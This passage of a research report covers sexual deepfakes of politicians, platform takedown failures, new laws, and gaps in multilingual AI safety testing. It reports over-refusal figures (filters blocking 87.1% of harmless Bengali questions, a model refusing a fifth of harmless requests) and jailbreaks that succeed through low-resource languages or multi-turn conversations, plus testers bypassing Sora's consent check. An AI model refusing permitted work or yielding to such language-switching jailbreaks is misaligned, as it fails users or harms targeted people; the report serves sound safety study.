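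Anyone who downloads such a model can run it on their own computer, where no company can filter the requests. The pictures may also never reach a public website. Several large deepfake sites have closed or lost their domains, and Shultz argues that production has since moved to less visible places. If so, searches of public sites would miss a growing share of the fakes, and finding fewer wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer were being made.

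Better guardrails at the large AI companies can stop people who wouldn't bother to look for a nudifier, but not people who are willing to look for one. Grok's users didn't have to find, install or pay for a special app, at least at first, and the woman's photograph was already in front of them. No study has measured how many of them switched to other tools when X tightened its limits.

### What happens after someone posts a fake?

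In its 2024 ruling, the Oversight Board compared two women, one Indian and one American, whose pictures Meta treated very differently. The Board identified them only as public figures, so they may not be politicians.

An Instagram account that posted only AI-made or manipulated images of Indian women shared a nude picture of one of them. A user reported it as pornography, but nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal in the same way. Meta decided that leaving the picture up had been a mistake only after the user went to the Oversight Board and the Board took up the case.

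The picture of the American woman appeared in a Facebook group for AI-made images. Meta's software removed it automatically because its fingerprint was already in a matching bank, where Meta stores the fingerprints of removed images.

The American woman's picture was in the bank because another user had posted an identical copy earlier, and Meta's specialists had judged that it broke the rules. Her picture needed human review too, but only once. When the Board asked why Meta hadn't banked the Indian woman's picture, Meta said it had relied on news reports about the American image and had seen none about the Indian one. It then added the Indian woman's picture to the bank.

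These are only two cases, and the Board chose them. The American picture was also a clearer violation because it broke a second rule by showing someone groping the woman. But Meta's explanation describes a general practice that favours people whom journalists write about. That practice can leave an Indian celebrity less protected, and it would almost certainly do the same to a county candidate.

Another weakness of matching banks is that they recognise only copies of known images, while a generator can produce a new picture of the same woman in seconds. Meta's teams must generally approve each addition to its banks, because a wrongly added image would cause wrongful removals across its platforms.

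Reporting these images is difficult even for experts. RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get such images removed, told the Board that it had never heard of the rule Meta applied in these cases. Meta called the offence "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and listed it under bullying, while RATI had been reporting AI-made images as nudity or sexual exploitation.

A woman with no public profile can find it even harder to get protection. The Oversight Board's 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerns a case from Colombia, Mexico and Peru. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the video as potentially harmful the next day, and two users later reported it, but nobody reviewed it. One of them, who said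 the video imitated a friend, appealed to the Board.

This time, Meta's specialists looked at the video and still left it up for adults only. Meta told the Board it had no sign that the woman was "a real person", because she hadn't reported the video herself. If she had, Meta would have removed it. But according to her friend, she had already closed her account, and the person who posted the video was still using her image to make more.

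Meta also accepts evidence from the police, the media and organisations that support victims. The Board concluded that, in practice, the only effective route for someone who isn't a public figure is to report the content herself. It ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended that the company treat AI-made sexual impersonation as a sign that the person hasn't consented. Meta had not properly carried out a similar recommendation from 2024. The Board also asked Meta to let users name trusted friends or relatives who can report on their behalf.

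It considered a system that would recognise the faces of users who opted in, but rejected the idea because of privacy risks and the biases of facial recognition. The drawback is that such a system could have protected women who aren't famous enough for a protected-person list.

After the American Sunlight Project told affected members of Congress about its findings in 2024, websites removed all or nearly all the sexual deepfakes of most of them. The researchers couldn't explain the removals, but they pointed to "a large disparity of privilege", since ordinary women would be very unlikely to get such a fast response.

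Seizing a deepfake site doesn't always remove every trace of it. In June 2026, authorities seized CFake, a large deepfake site. More than a month later, Shultz found 47 records from it in Google's index that matched politicians' names. Tech Times UK reported that the researchers couldn't find these records through an ordinary Google search, which limits the damage.

### What do the new laws require?

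The EU and the United States have passed laws on sexual deepfakes that act at different stages. The EU's ban, part of its AI Act, applies from 2 December 2026. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in 2025.

| Law | What it requires | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudifying systems | Prohibits AI systems designed to make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent | Before anyone makes an image |
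| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal offence | Prohibits publishing such images, including deepfakes, or threatening to | When someone publishes or threatens to |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, duty of platforms | Platforms must remove the image within 48 hours of a notification | After someone has found and reported it |

The American deadline is a big change from the Indian woman's case, in which Meta closed the report and left the picture up because no one had reviewed the report within 48 hours. Britain has also set a 48-hour limit, and India requires removal within 24 hours of a complaint. The EU has no fixed deadline. Its Digital Services Act places the strictest duties on very large platforms and search engines, but most of the 200 sites that Shultz and colleagues searched are small and often based outside the EU.

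A removal deadline only helps a woman once somebody knows about the fake, and a council candidate may not hear about it until after the election. The site's operators also have to comply. If they are anonymous and ignore the law, prosecutors may have to seize the domain, as the Manhattan District Attorney's office did with 12 deepfake sites in September 2026. Eight of these sites were in the EU audit, and their closure ended the exposure of 19 politicians.

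The EU's ban doesn't depend on anyone finding a picture or recognising the woman in it, so it could protect little-known candidates as well as ministers, but its effect will depend on enforcement. In an open letter quoted by Rochel, 119 members of the European Parliament wrote, "A ban on paper protects nobody as long as it isn't enforced." Euronews (2026) reports that the ban applies to everyone who deploys an AI system, but many nudifier operators are hard to identify or outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of downloadable models too. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility. Those companies could cut off a nudifier sold as a service, but not a model that someone has already downloaded.

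## Why are the same languages, countries and people tested first?

AI companies can't test their guardrails for every language, election and person, and most of the factors they weigh when choosing what to test favour English, large markets and famous people. As a result, they tend to know least about the languages in which their guardrails are most likely to be weak.

### What decides where the testing goes?

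Companies rarely publish how they divide up their testing, so outsiders can't tell how much weight they give each consideration. The most obvious consideration is the number of users, since a failure in a widely used language affects more people. Yong and colleagues observe that developers mostly red-team in the languages they used for later training. Meta's report on Llama 3, for example, gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Another team has since adapted Llama 3, an open model, for Indonesian, which wasn't among the eight.

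Companies also prioritise the most severe harms, such as help with building weapons. This favours English, because most of the tests for these harms are in English. It also favours famous people. A fake video of a president announcing a war could cause panic in several countries, while a fake of a county candidate taking a bribe might make her lose the election. A company that ranks harms by how many people they affect will test for fakes of the president first.

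Cost is another reason to start with English. A company's own staff can write English prompts and judge the answers, but for Hausa it has to find fluent speakers, teach them its safety policy and have someone check their work. Mustafa and Wu (2026) give two examples in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. Professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour adapting the prompts in RTP-LX, a test of toxic language, into 28 languages. Building AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions.

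Wages alone probably don't explain why large companies test so few languages. Suppose it takes half an hour to write a prompt and check the answer. At $54 an hour, 100 prompts would cost $2,700 per language, or $135,000 for 50 languages. That is a lot for a university team but very little for a leading AI company. Finding and managing qualified people in 50 languages may be harder than paying them.

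Legal risk leads companies to focus on countries that have relevant laws and can enforce them. When X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, it set stricter limits in places where such images were illegal. But a law doesn't guarantee attention. Most chatbots kept ranking Brazilian candidates after a court banned the practice. Famous people also have lawyers, which makes a fake of a film star a bigger legal risk than a fake of a councillor.

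Press attention can also prompt companies to act. Google blocked election questions in Gemini after a Dutch news programme contacted it, and Meta relied on news reports when it added a fake of an American woman to its matching bank. Journalists are more likely to notice failures that involve a language they speak or a person they recognise.

These considerations can reinforce each other. Lemofouet and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies, describe a cycle in which models learn too little of a language for safety training to work well, while poor tests make the problem hard to see. Low usage may add to this cycle. If a chatbot answers badly in Hausa, its bilingual users may switch to English, which makes Hausa look even less important to test.

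### What happens to a small language in a large test?

Suppose a company has 10,000 harmful test prompts and shares them out by usage. English accounts for half of all use and Language B for 0.1%, so English gets 5,000 prompts and Language B gets 10. The true failure rates, which the company doesn't know, are 2% in English and 10% in Language B. If each prompt fails independently, the chance that the test finds no failures in Language B is:

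P(no failures) = (1 − 0.10)^10 ≈ 0.35

| Invented figures | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 5,000 | 10 |
| True failure rate | 2% | 10% |
| Expected failures in the test | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of finding no failures | almost 0% | 35% |

So about a third of the time, the language with five times the failure rate gets a perfect score. Another 39% of the time, exactly one prompt fails, which the company might dismiss as a fluke. If the ten prompts also have to cover ten kinds of harm, each kind gets a single prompt.

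Developers also use the failures they find as training examples. Here they would have about 100 examples in English and perhaps one in Language B. Even if they fixed every failure they found, the gap between the two languages could widen.

Moving 90 prompts from English to Language B would nearly solve the problem. English would still have 4,910 prompts, and the chance of finding no failures in Language B would fall to less than 1 in 30,000. But giving 90 more prompts to each of 50 such languages would take 4,500 away from English. The company would have to run a larger test or accept a much less thorough one in English.

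The same approach is even worse for little-known people. If a company divided its image tests according to how often users ask for each name, it would run none for a candidate for county office.

### How much safety research covers only English?

Companies can also learn about failures from outside researchers, but most of that work is in English as well. Yong and colleagues examined nearly 300 papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology. They searched for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety" and discarded the 28% of papers that were about something else. The table shows the remaining papers, with shares calculated from their yearly counts.

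| Year | English-only papers | Other papers | English-only share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86 |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73 |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85 |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76 |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77 |
| All years | 169 | 49 | 78 |

Yong and colleagues emphasise that the gap grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but it grew mainly because the whole field did. The English-only share stayed at around three quarters or a little more, and researchers published more papers that covered other languages in 2024 than in the previous four years combined.

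Papers on languages other than English also tend to be less detailed. Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English, and it usually appeared alongside several others. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never named the language studied, so readers could easily assume the results apply to every language.

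The survey's search terms may have missed some research on hate speech, which has been studied a good deal in African languages. But Yong and colleagues chose these conferences because they considered them the most linguistically diverse in the field, so safety research elsewhere may focus even more on English.

Of 24 leading models whose developers published reports, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Some other developers may have done this work without reporting it.

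### How good are the tests in other languages?

Standard tests, known as benchmarks, now cover far more languages than they used to, but often superficially. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks of all kinds. Together they covered 219 languages, but 36% of those languages appeared in only one benchmark.

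Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and ten benchmarks of general abilities. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do. Researchers can evidently build tests in these languages but have done so less often for safety.

Translation from English is the most common way to produce the data, though most benchmarks combine it with other methods. Only two of the 37 are fully translated, and eight consist entirely of material by native speakers. The team behind one benchmark found that ChatGPT's guardrails interfered with translation. It refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers.

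The bigger problem is that some harms have no English test question to translate. According to Mustafa and Wu's scores, 12 of the 27 safety benchmarks apply a Western list of harms without local changes, and only seven use categories developed locally. One of the seven, IndoSafety, has categories for regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretations of Pancasila, Indonesia's founding philosophy. Two widely used Western lists include none of these. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that, when answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English would be unlikely to cover those products.

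Benchmarks with local content can produce very different results. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53% of the time on FLAMES, which draws on Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese-language tests. The prompts in FLAMES were also more adversarial, so the local content may explain only part of the difference.

Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks use only the standard form of a language, although many people write in dialect or mix languages. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese.

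Only five benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically. One of them tested filters that block text that is statistically unusual according to a model, and these filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali.

The review's scores involve some judgement. When a second person rescored 12 benchmarks, the two scorers gave the same score only 51% of the time, though they rarely differed by more than one point on the three-point scale. They agreed most on local harms, so those counts are among the more reliable.

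A large benchmark can also contain little material in a particular language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined 20 datasets for material in Hausa, Swahili and French. It found no Hausa or Swahili material by native speakers on self-harm or sexual content. A company that wanted to test how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user writing in Hausa would have had to start with translations or write its own prompts.

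Onuoha and colleagues argue that developers fix what is easy to test. In 2023, a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of attempted jailbreaks in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski repeated the work on commercial models in 2026 and found that developers had largely fixed the problem for single translated requests. But in conversations with several messages, the models still gave harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Translated lists of single requests have been available for years, while realistic conversations in low-resource languages are scarce. This pattern fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because longer conversations may be harder to guard in any language.

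### Why are tests for the gravest risks mostly in English?

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that tests of whether AI will help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are especially concentrated in English. If companies tested according to severity alone, they would run these tests in many languages, since one successful attempt to get help could be catastrophic. The brief, published in July by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

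Part of the reason is that few people have the necessary skills. To judge whether an answer in Hausa would help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs to know both Hausa and biology very well. The prompts themselves can also be dangerous. Any translator, translation service or labelling platform that handles them might leak them, and export-control laws may limit which foreign experts can see them.

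English-only tests could also underestimate what a model knows, because some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages. It is unclear whether weaker protection outside English comes from the models, the filters or both, so the Forum recommends testing models and filters separately.

The Forum proposes dividing languages into tiers. High-priority languages would get full testing, others would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some targeted research. Companies would choose languages based on number of speakers, regional threats and how likely attackers are to exploit weak protection. The Forum wants jailbreak testing to cover more languages, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary users do. The advice is sensible, but the brief doesn't assign languages to tiers or report whether any company has adopted them.

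### What did companies promise in New Delhi?

At an international AI summit in India on 19 February 2026, a group of companies promised to improve testing in neglected languages under the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer.

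The two New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments are to publish anonymised information about how people use AI, and to work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing in under-represented languages and cultures, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Companies keep their "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

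As IANS describes it, the promise on languages is mainly about making AI work better for more people. A company could therefore keep it by checking whether its chatbot answers accurately in Hindi, without checking whether it refuses harmful requests. Anthropic added several low-resource languages to its published tests that same month, but those tests measure accuracy. The Asia Group's account gives the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, as the deadline for the information on usage, but it gives no deadline for the language tests.

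Nolan (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that the summit's official outcome left out many of the dangers discussed there.

Much of the follow-up has been advice and plans for monitoring. In April, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, warned that the commitments could become a box-checking exercise. They called for independent testing and for companies to publish their results regularly. The Frontier Model Forum's brief cites the commitments as recognition of the problem. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, promises in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track how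 companies and governments act on their summit commitments. Companies are expected to report their progress through the Hiroshama AI Process, an existing international reporting framework.

Commercial interest may do more than the promise, at least for some languages. Nolan reports that India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the company is working with three Indian organisations on locally relevant tests. The size of that market gives Anthropic a reason to test in Hindi or Tamil, but not in Hausa.

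### Should companies test the biggest languages first?

With a limited budget, there is a good case for starting where most users are. Suppose the company in the earlier example receives a million harmful requests, split between languages in proportion to overall use. Of these, 500,000 are in English, and 2% succeed, producing 10,000 unsafe answers. Another 1,000 are in Language B, and 10% succeed, producing 100. Lowering the English failure rate from 2% to 1.9% would prevent 500 unsafe answers, five times as many as eliminating every failure in Language B.

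This calculation assumes that people stay in their own language. Suppose instead that users translate 1% of the 490,000 requests that failed in English and try them again in Language B. That adds 4,900 requests and, at the same guardrail failure rate, 490 unsafe answers. Fixing Language B would then prevent 590 unsafe answers, more than the improvement in English would. The choice depends heavily on how many people switch languages, but the studies of translated requests measured only how often switching works, not how often people try it.

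Attackers could also switch to the language with the next-weakest guardrails once the company has fixed Language B. This favors setting a minimum standard in every language, like the one in the Forum's lowest tier, over perfecting one small language at a time. The threat is limited, though, because models are often less capable in the languages where they refuse least.

Which model looks safer can depend on whether a company worries more about ordinary users or attackers. Yong and colleagues recalculated results from an early test that scored models from 0 to 100 for harmlessness in ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2), but its worst score was lower (62.6, in Bengali, against 70.1, in Japanese). The worst score matters more when an attacker can choose any of the ten languages.

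Counting users makes even less sense for images and voices, because the person depicted may not be a user. A company's number of Kenyan users is therefore the wrong basis for deciding how well to protect Kenyan candidates.

A company that protects presidents first can still find out whether councillors are protected without testing every councillor. If its generator relies on a list of famous names, a random sample of 50 councillors would probably expose the problem.

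## What narrows the gaps, and what does it cost?

Safety training in more languages can prevent most of a model's unsafe answers in languages other than English, but the model often loses some general ability or refuses more harmless requests. Narrowing the gaps between countries, and between famous and less famous people, depends less on training than on rules, contacts and lists that someone has to keep up to date.

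### Training on harmful requests in more languages

The most direct remedy is to give a model examples, in many languages, of what to refuse and what to answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested this on small open models, using more than a million prompts in 44 languages. Other language models had generated these prompts from 2,500 English ones. The collection includes harmless prompts worded almost identically to the harmful ones, so the model also learns what not to refuse.

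The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate good refusals and good answers. During preference training, each model then generated its own answers and learned to favour the better ones. The table shows results on a separate multilingual test and scores for general knowledge and school mathematics.

| Model and stage | Unsafe answers (%) | Refusals of harmless requests (%) | Knowledge score | Maths score |
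|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 15.9 | 4.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.7 | 14.1 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| After preference training too | 2.0 | 5.3 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 21.5 | 2.7 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.3 | 28.4 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| After preference training too | 2.9 | 19.8 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B, before | 10.3 | 10.3 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.0 | 13.4 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
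| After preference training too | 1.4 | 6.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 |

Unsafe answers fell by 86–87% in all three models, and by nearly as much in languages missing from the training data. But maths scores dropped by 7 to 16 points, and Olmo refused a fifth of harmless requests after training. The researchers suspect that the general examples they mixed in caused part of the drop in maths scores, so a better mix might reduce it.

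The over-refusal figures are less reliable. Fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals of "harmless" prompts may have been reasonable. But the harmless test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, which may have made them easy for the trained models. On an unrelated test of over-refusal, Llama's rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although refusal seems appropriate for about a fifth of that test's prompts.

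More training data isn't always better. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, training open models to copy a stronger model's refusals raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points, until the researchers removed the ambiguous examples. Teaching a model a new language can also weaken its existing safety training, even if all the new text is harmless, which is a risk for small teams adapting open models to African languages.

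Safety training may also reduce a model's usefulness more in some languages than in others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared the safety and usefulness of models with and without safety training in each language. The training tended to reduce usefulness more in other languages than in English. Qwen3 was an exception, but only because its safety training hardly took effect outside English.

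### Aligning answers across languages

Some methods try to make refusals learned in a few languages carry over to the rest, which would avoid the need for training data in every language. *LASA* first finds the middle layer where requests with the same meaning look most alike across languages. It then trains a small classifier at that layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and trains the model to take the classifier's signal into account when it answers.

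The training data covered only English, Chinese and Korean. The table compares LASA with ordinary preference training on the same three languages. The figures are averages over two sets of harmful requests, and some are calculated from the paper's separate results.

| Unsafe answers (%) | Ten-language average | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 24.7 | 52 | 52 |
| Ordinary preference training | 4.4 | 12 | 22 |
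| LASA | 2.8 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 18.8 | 39.5 | 71 |
| Ordinary preference training | 10.7 | 19.5 | 65 |
| LASA | 4.1 | 10.5 | 19 |

For Llama, ordinary training produced most of the improvement. LASA's clearest advantage is in Swahili, especially for Qwen, though both models still gave far more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English (0.5%). General ability held steady, but the tests of it weren't designed to include harmless questions that look harmful, so they could miss a rise in over-refusal. LASA also did worse when the harmful meaning was only implied.

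*Who Bridges Safety?* changes less of the model. It updates under 1% of the parameters, choosing those that support refusal in both English and other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, this cut unsafe answers from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili and from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali. Ordinary fine-tuning barely helped in Swahili and made the Bengali results slightly worse. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) calculates a direct change to the model's weights, without retraining. The gains were largest in low-resource languages and very small models, so this could suit teams with little computing power.

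*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to behave in other languages as it already does in a better-protected one. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests in Swahili from 95% to 64%, with little loss of general ability, but the model still has little protection in that language.

Developers who can't train in every language could at least choose languages from several families. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. It also found that making a small model reply in the user's own language could make it less safe.

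### Translating into English before filtering

A company whose best filter is its English one can translate each request into English and filter the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers mostly at Meta, tested this on toxic text in 17 languages. The researchers scored each system by how reliably it ranked toxic text above harmless text. The best translation system beat the best off-the-shelf filter in 13 of 16 languages. It did less well against filters trained on the same kind of text as the test, winning in three of seven languages.

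Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text, where translators are better. Translation can therefore improve filtering in almost every language and still widen the gap between them.

Language models also sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, which leaves the filter with nothing useful to check. Extra training in translation reduced these refusals in every language, and people who checked a sample found none. But this training could make detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

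*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation errors are especially likely with dialects and mixed languages. If a translator turns the slur "banana" into the name of a fruit, the filter can't detect the insult. A plainly worded request for help with a weapon should be easier to translate accurately, so results for insults may understate how well translating before filtering works on dangerous requests. Translation also adds a delay and a second system to pay for.

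### Filters trained on many languages

A multilingual filter can check chatbot messages without translating them, but its developers usually use translation to create the training data. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups and trains on one or two well-resourced languages from each, 13 in total. This is cheap, but protection in the other 87 languages depends entirely on how well the training carries over to them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses translated examples in 46 languages, including seven low-resource African ones, and pairs harmful examples with similar harmless ones. Its developers didn't translate the examples of disguised attacks, because the disguises were specific to English, so the filter may be worse at spotting disguised requests in other languages.

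In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) involved native speakers much more closely. The researchers created prompts about realistic situations in African countries, in English and ten African languages. Native speakers judged whether the situations were plausible, labelled the prompts and checked the translations. Nearly half of the existing filters scored 53 or less out of 100 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in the African languages. Some mostly missed harm, while others mostly raised false alarms.

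Azime and colleagues then trained a filter that runs on modest hardware and performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. They also fine-tuned chatbots on the same material. One chatbot, Tiny Aya Earth, improved from 75.5 to 86.8 at recognising harmful prompts in African languages, and more of its replies were proper refusals instead of broken text. Another got much better at recognising harmful prompts in English but worse at naming the kind of harm.

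Local data seems worth the effort of collecting. Lemofouet and colleagues report that a filter for South-East Asian languages, trained partly on locally sourced prompts, improved on a standard English-centred filter by 48%. The developers of a Singaporean filter found that adding crudely translated examples made it worse.

Better filters also carry a political risk. At least 22 countries require automated moderation that removes disfavoured speech, according to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026). A government could use an accurate Amharic filter to find its critics as well as to block hate speech.

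### Keeping up with elections

A company preparing for a country's election needs to know the voting rules, the candidates and any local laws on AI. The election authority can supply much of this and correct mistakes. Local fact-checkers can warn the company about a false story before it reaches the national press. Outside help can work quickly. Copilot, for example, blocked far more German questions after AlgorithmWatch reported the gap.

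All of this goes out of date because registration deadlines move, courts disqualify candidates, and the person who answered emails at the last election may have left. A new model can also undo a safeguard, as probably happened with Meta AI in Brazil, so companies need to repeat their election tests after every major update.

The cost depends on how local the protection is. If a company pays one specialist for three months on each of 80 national elections a year, that amounts to 20 full-time jobs, which a leading AI company could easily afford. But if one country also elects councillors in 1,500 wards with eight candidates each, that adds 12,000 names to cover, and the final list may appear only weeks before the vote.

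Companies also have to decide how far to trust the election authority. A commission controlled by the ruling party might give accurate polling hours but ask companies to block lawful criticism. Companies could get a second opinion from independent fact-checkers and election observers, but small organisations need funding to do this work, and relying on an AI company for that funding could compromise their independence.

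A cheaper minimum is to link to official voting information in every country, in the languages voters use there. This wouldn't prevent fake photographs of candidates, but it would be safer than an answer based on last year's voting rules.

### Listing the famous, opting out, or asking for consent

To protect people by default, companies that make image and voice generators can block a list of famous people, let anyone opt out, or require consent before the generator imitates any real person. The table shows how each default would treat three people.

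| Person | List of famous people | Opt-out | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village councillor | Unprotected unless the company adds her | Protected once she opts out with each company | Protected from the start |
| Satirist drawing a president | Blocked | Free to draw until the president opts out | Blocked unless the president agrees |
| Woman who doesn't know she is a target | Unprotected unless she is on the list | Unprotected unless she has already opted out | Protected from the start |

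Only a consent requirement reliably protects a woman who doesn't know that someone is making a fake picture of her. She has no reason to fill in a form until she finds out, and by then the picture may already be online. But the company has to enforce the requirement. Testers got around Sora's within a day, and a nudifier app won't have one.

Requiring consent is the worst default for satire, since few presidents would agree to be mocked. A list of protected people is almost as bad, because the people on it are often the ones satirists most want to draw. An opt-out seems less restrictive, but it lets the most powerful people block jokes about themselves.

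An exception for obvious cartoons would solve much of this problem, but if it covered everyone, bullies could use it against classmates. Limiting it to senior politicians would again require a list, though this one would permit pictures instead of blocking them. Leaving a politician off this list would prevent a satirist from making a cartoon, whereas leaving someone off a list of protected people exposes them to fakes.

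A news broadcaster might want to dub a president's speech into Swahili in the president's own voice. A list or a consent rule would block this, and an exemption for journalists would force the company to decide who counts as one. Consent rules also hinder ordinary uses, such as repairing a photograph of a dead grandparent.

The defaults also differ in whose biometric data they require, meaning measurements of a face or voice that can identify someone. To recognise uploaded photographs, a company using a list must store measurements of everyone on it. An effective opt-out needs the same data from anyone who wants protection, so the councillor would have to provide measurements of her face to stop others from copying it. With a consent rule, only people who agree to appear need to provide measurements. For everyone else, the company only has to detect that an upload shows a real person.

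Long lists cause more mistakes too. If the software compares each upload with N stored faces, and each comparison has a probability f of a false match, then:

P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose the software mistakes one person for another in 1 of every 100,000 comparisons, and that the comparisons are independent. Checking uploads against a list of 1,000 celebrities would then wrongly block about 1% of harmless uploads. Checking them against a register of 100,000 people who had opted out would wrongly block 63%. Requiring a closer match would reduce these errors but miss more of the people on the register. A consent check compares each upload with only one person, so it would make this mistake only once in 100,000 checks.

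Requiring consent seems the best default for realistic pictures and cloned voices, because it protects the people whom the other defaults miss. If cartoons of senior politicians were exempt, satirists would mainly lose realistic fakes, which are also the most likely to fool voters.

### Is better training enough?

Some researchers expect better models and training methods to close the language gap. Lucas and colleagues argue that training a finished model to refuse isn't enough. They want developers to build in safety during pretraining, and they want affected communities to help decide what counts as harm.

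Some strong models already come close to equal protection, which is the best evidence on the technical side. An AI judge scored GPT-5.6 Luna 96.7 out of 100 for safely handling Azime and colleagues' prompts in African languages and 98.8 in English. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 32.2 and 76.0. The judge was another GPT-5.6 model, so it may have scored Luna too highly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two models.

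*LASA* offers a reason to expect this pattern. In one family of models, the classifier's accuracy at recognising harm in Swahili closely followed the curve

accuracy = c(1 − a·e^(−b·M))

where M is the model's general knowledge score in Swahili and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Accuracy rises quickly as the model gets better at the language, then levels off. But a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit a small number of models. Understanding a request may also not be enough to produce a refusal. Oppong and colleagues, who found that most of the English refusal signal was missing in four African languages, suggest that models can represent a harmful meaning without connecting it to refusal.

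Lucas and colleagues' strongest technical evidence that safety training can create the gap comes from Llama 2. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers at rates of 77% to 80% in both high- and low-resource languages. Afterwards, the rate was 36% in high-resource languages and 57% in low-resource ones. They attribute this to reward models, which picked the better of two answers only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance.

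These figures come mainly from one 2024 study and need replication, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge. Newer reward models are better. Lucas and colleagues also attribute a striking failure in Javanese to GPT-5 in their introduction and to GPT-4 later, citing the same 2024 study both times, so this example isn't good evidence about current models.

In an experiment by Lucas and colleagues, the best of 20 filters was 82.8% accurate on standard American English but averaged 67.1% across 50 other English dialects. Training on dialect examples almost eliminated the average gap, though filters still missed harmful text 5.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often in six of the dialects. The researchers emphasise the gaps that remained, but the result also shows that later training can fix much of the problem.

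They say that building safety in during pretraining reduces harm by 78–89%. But the title of the paper they cite describes its model as "instruction finetuned", so the method may have been applied after pretraining. Recent methods that work on finished models achieve similar reductions, including 86–87% in *How I Aligned Your Model* and 89% on average for Llama in *LASA*. The tests differ, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that training finished models is "structurally ineffective".

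Even if that claim is wrong, companies have reason to involve communities, because testing only translated requests will miss many local failures. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, replacing generic terms in harmful requests with local names and organisations hardly changed how often models failed, but the generic and local versions had fewer than half of their failures in common.

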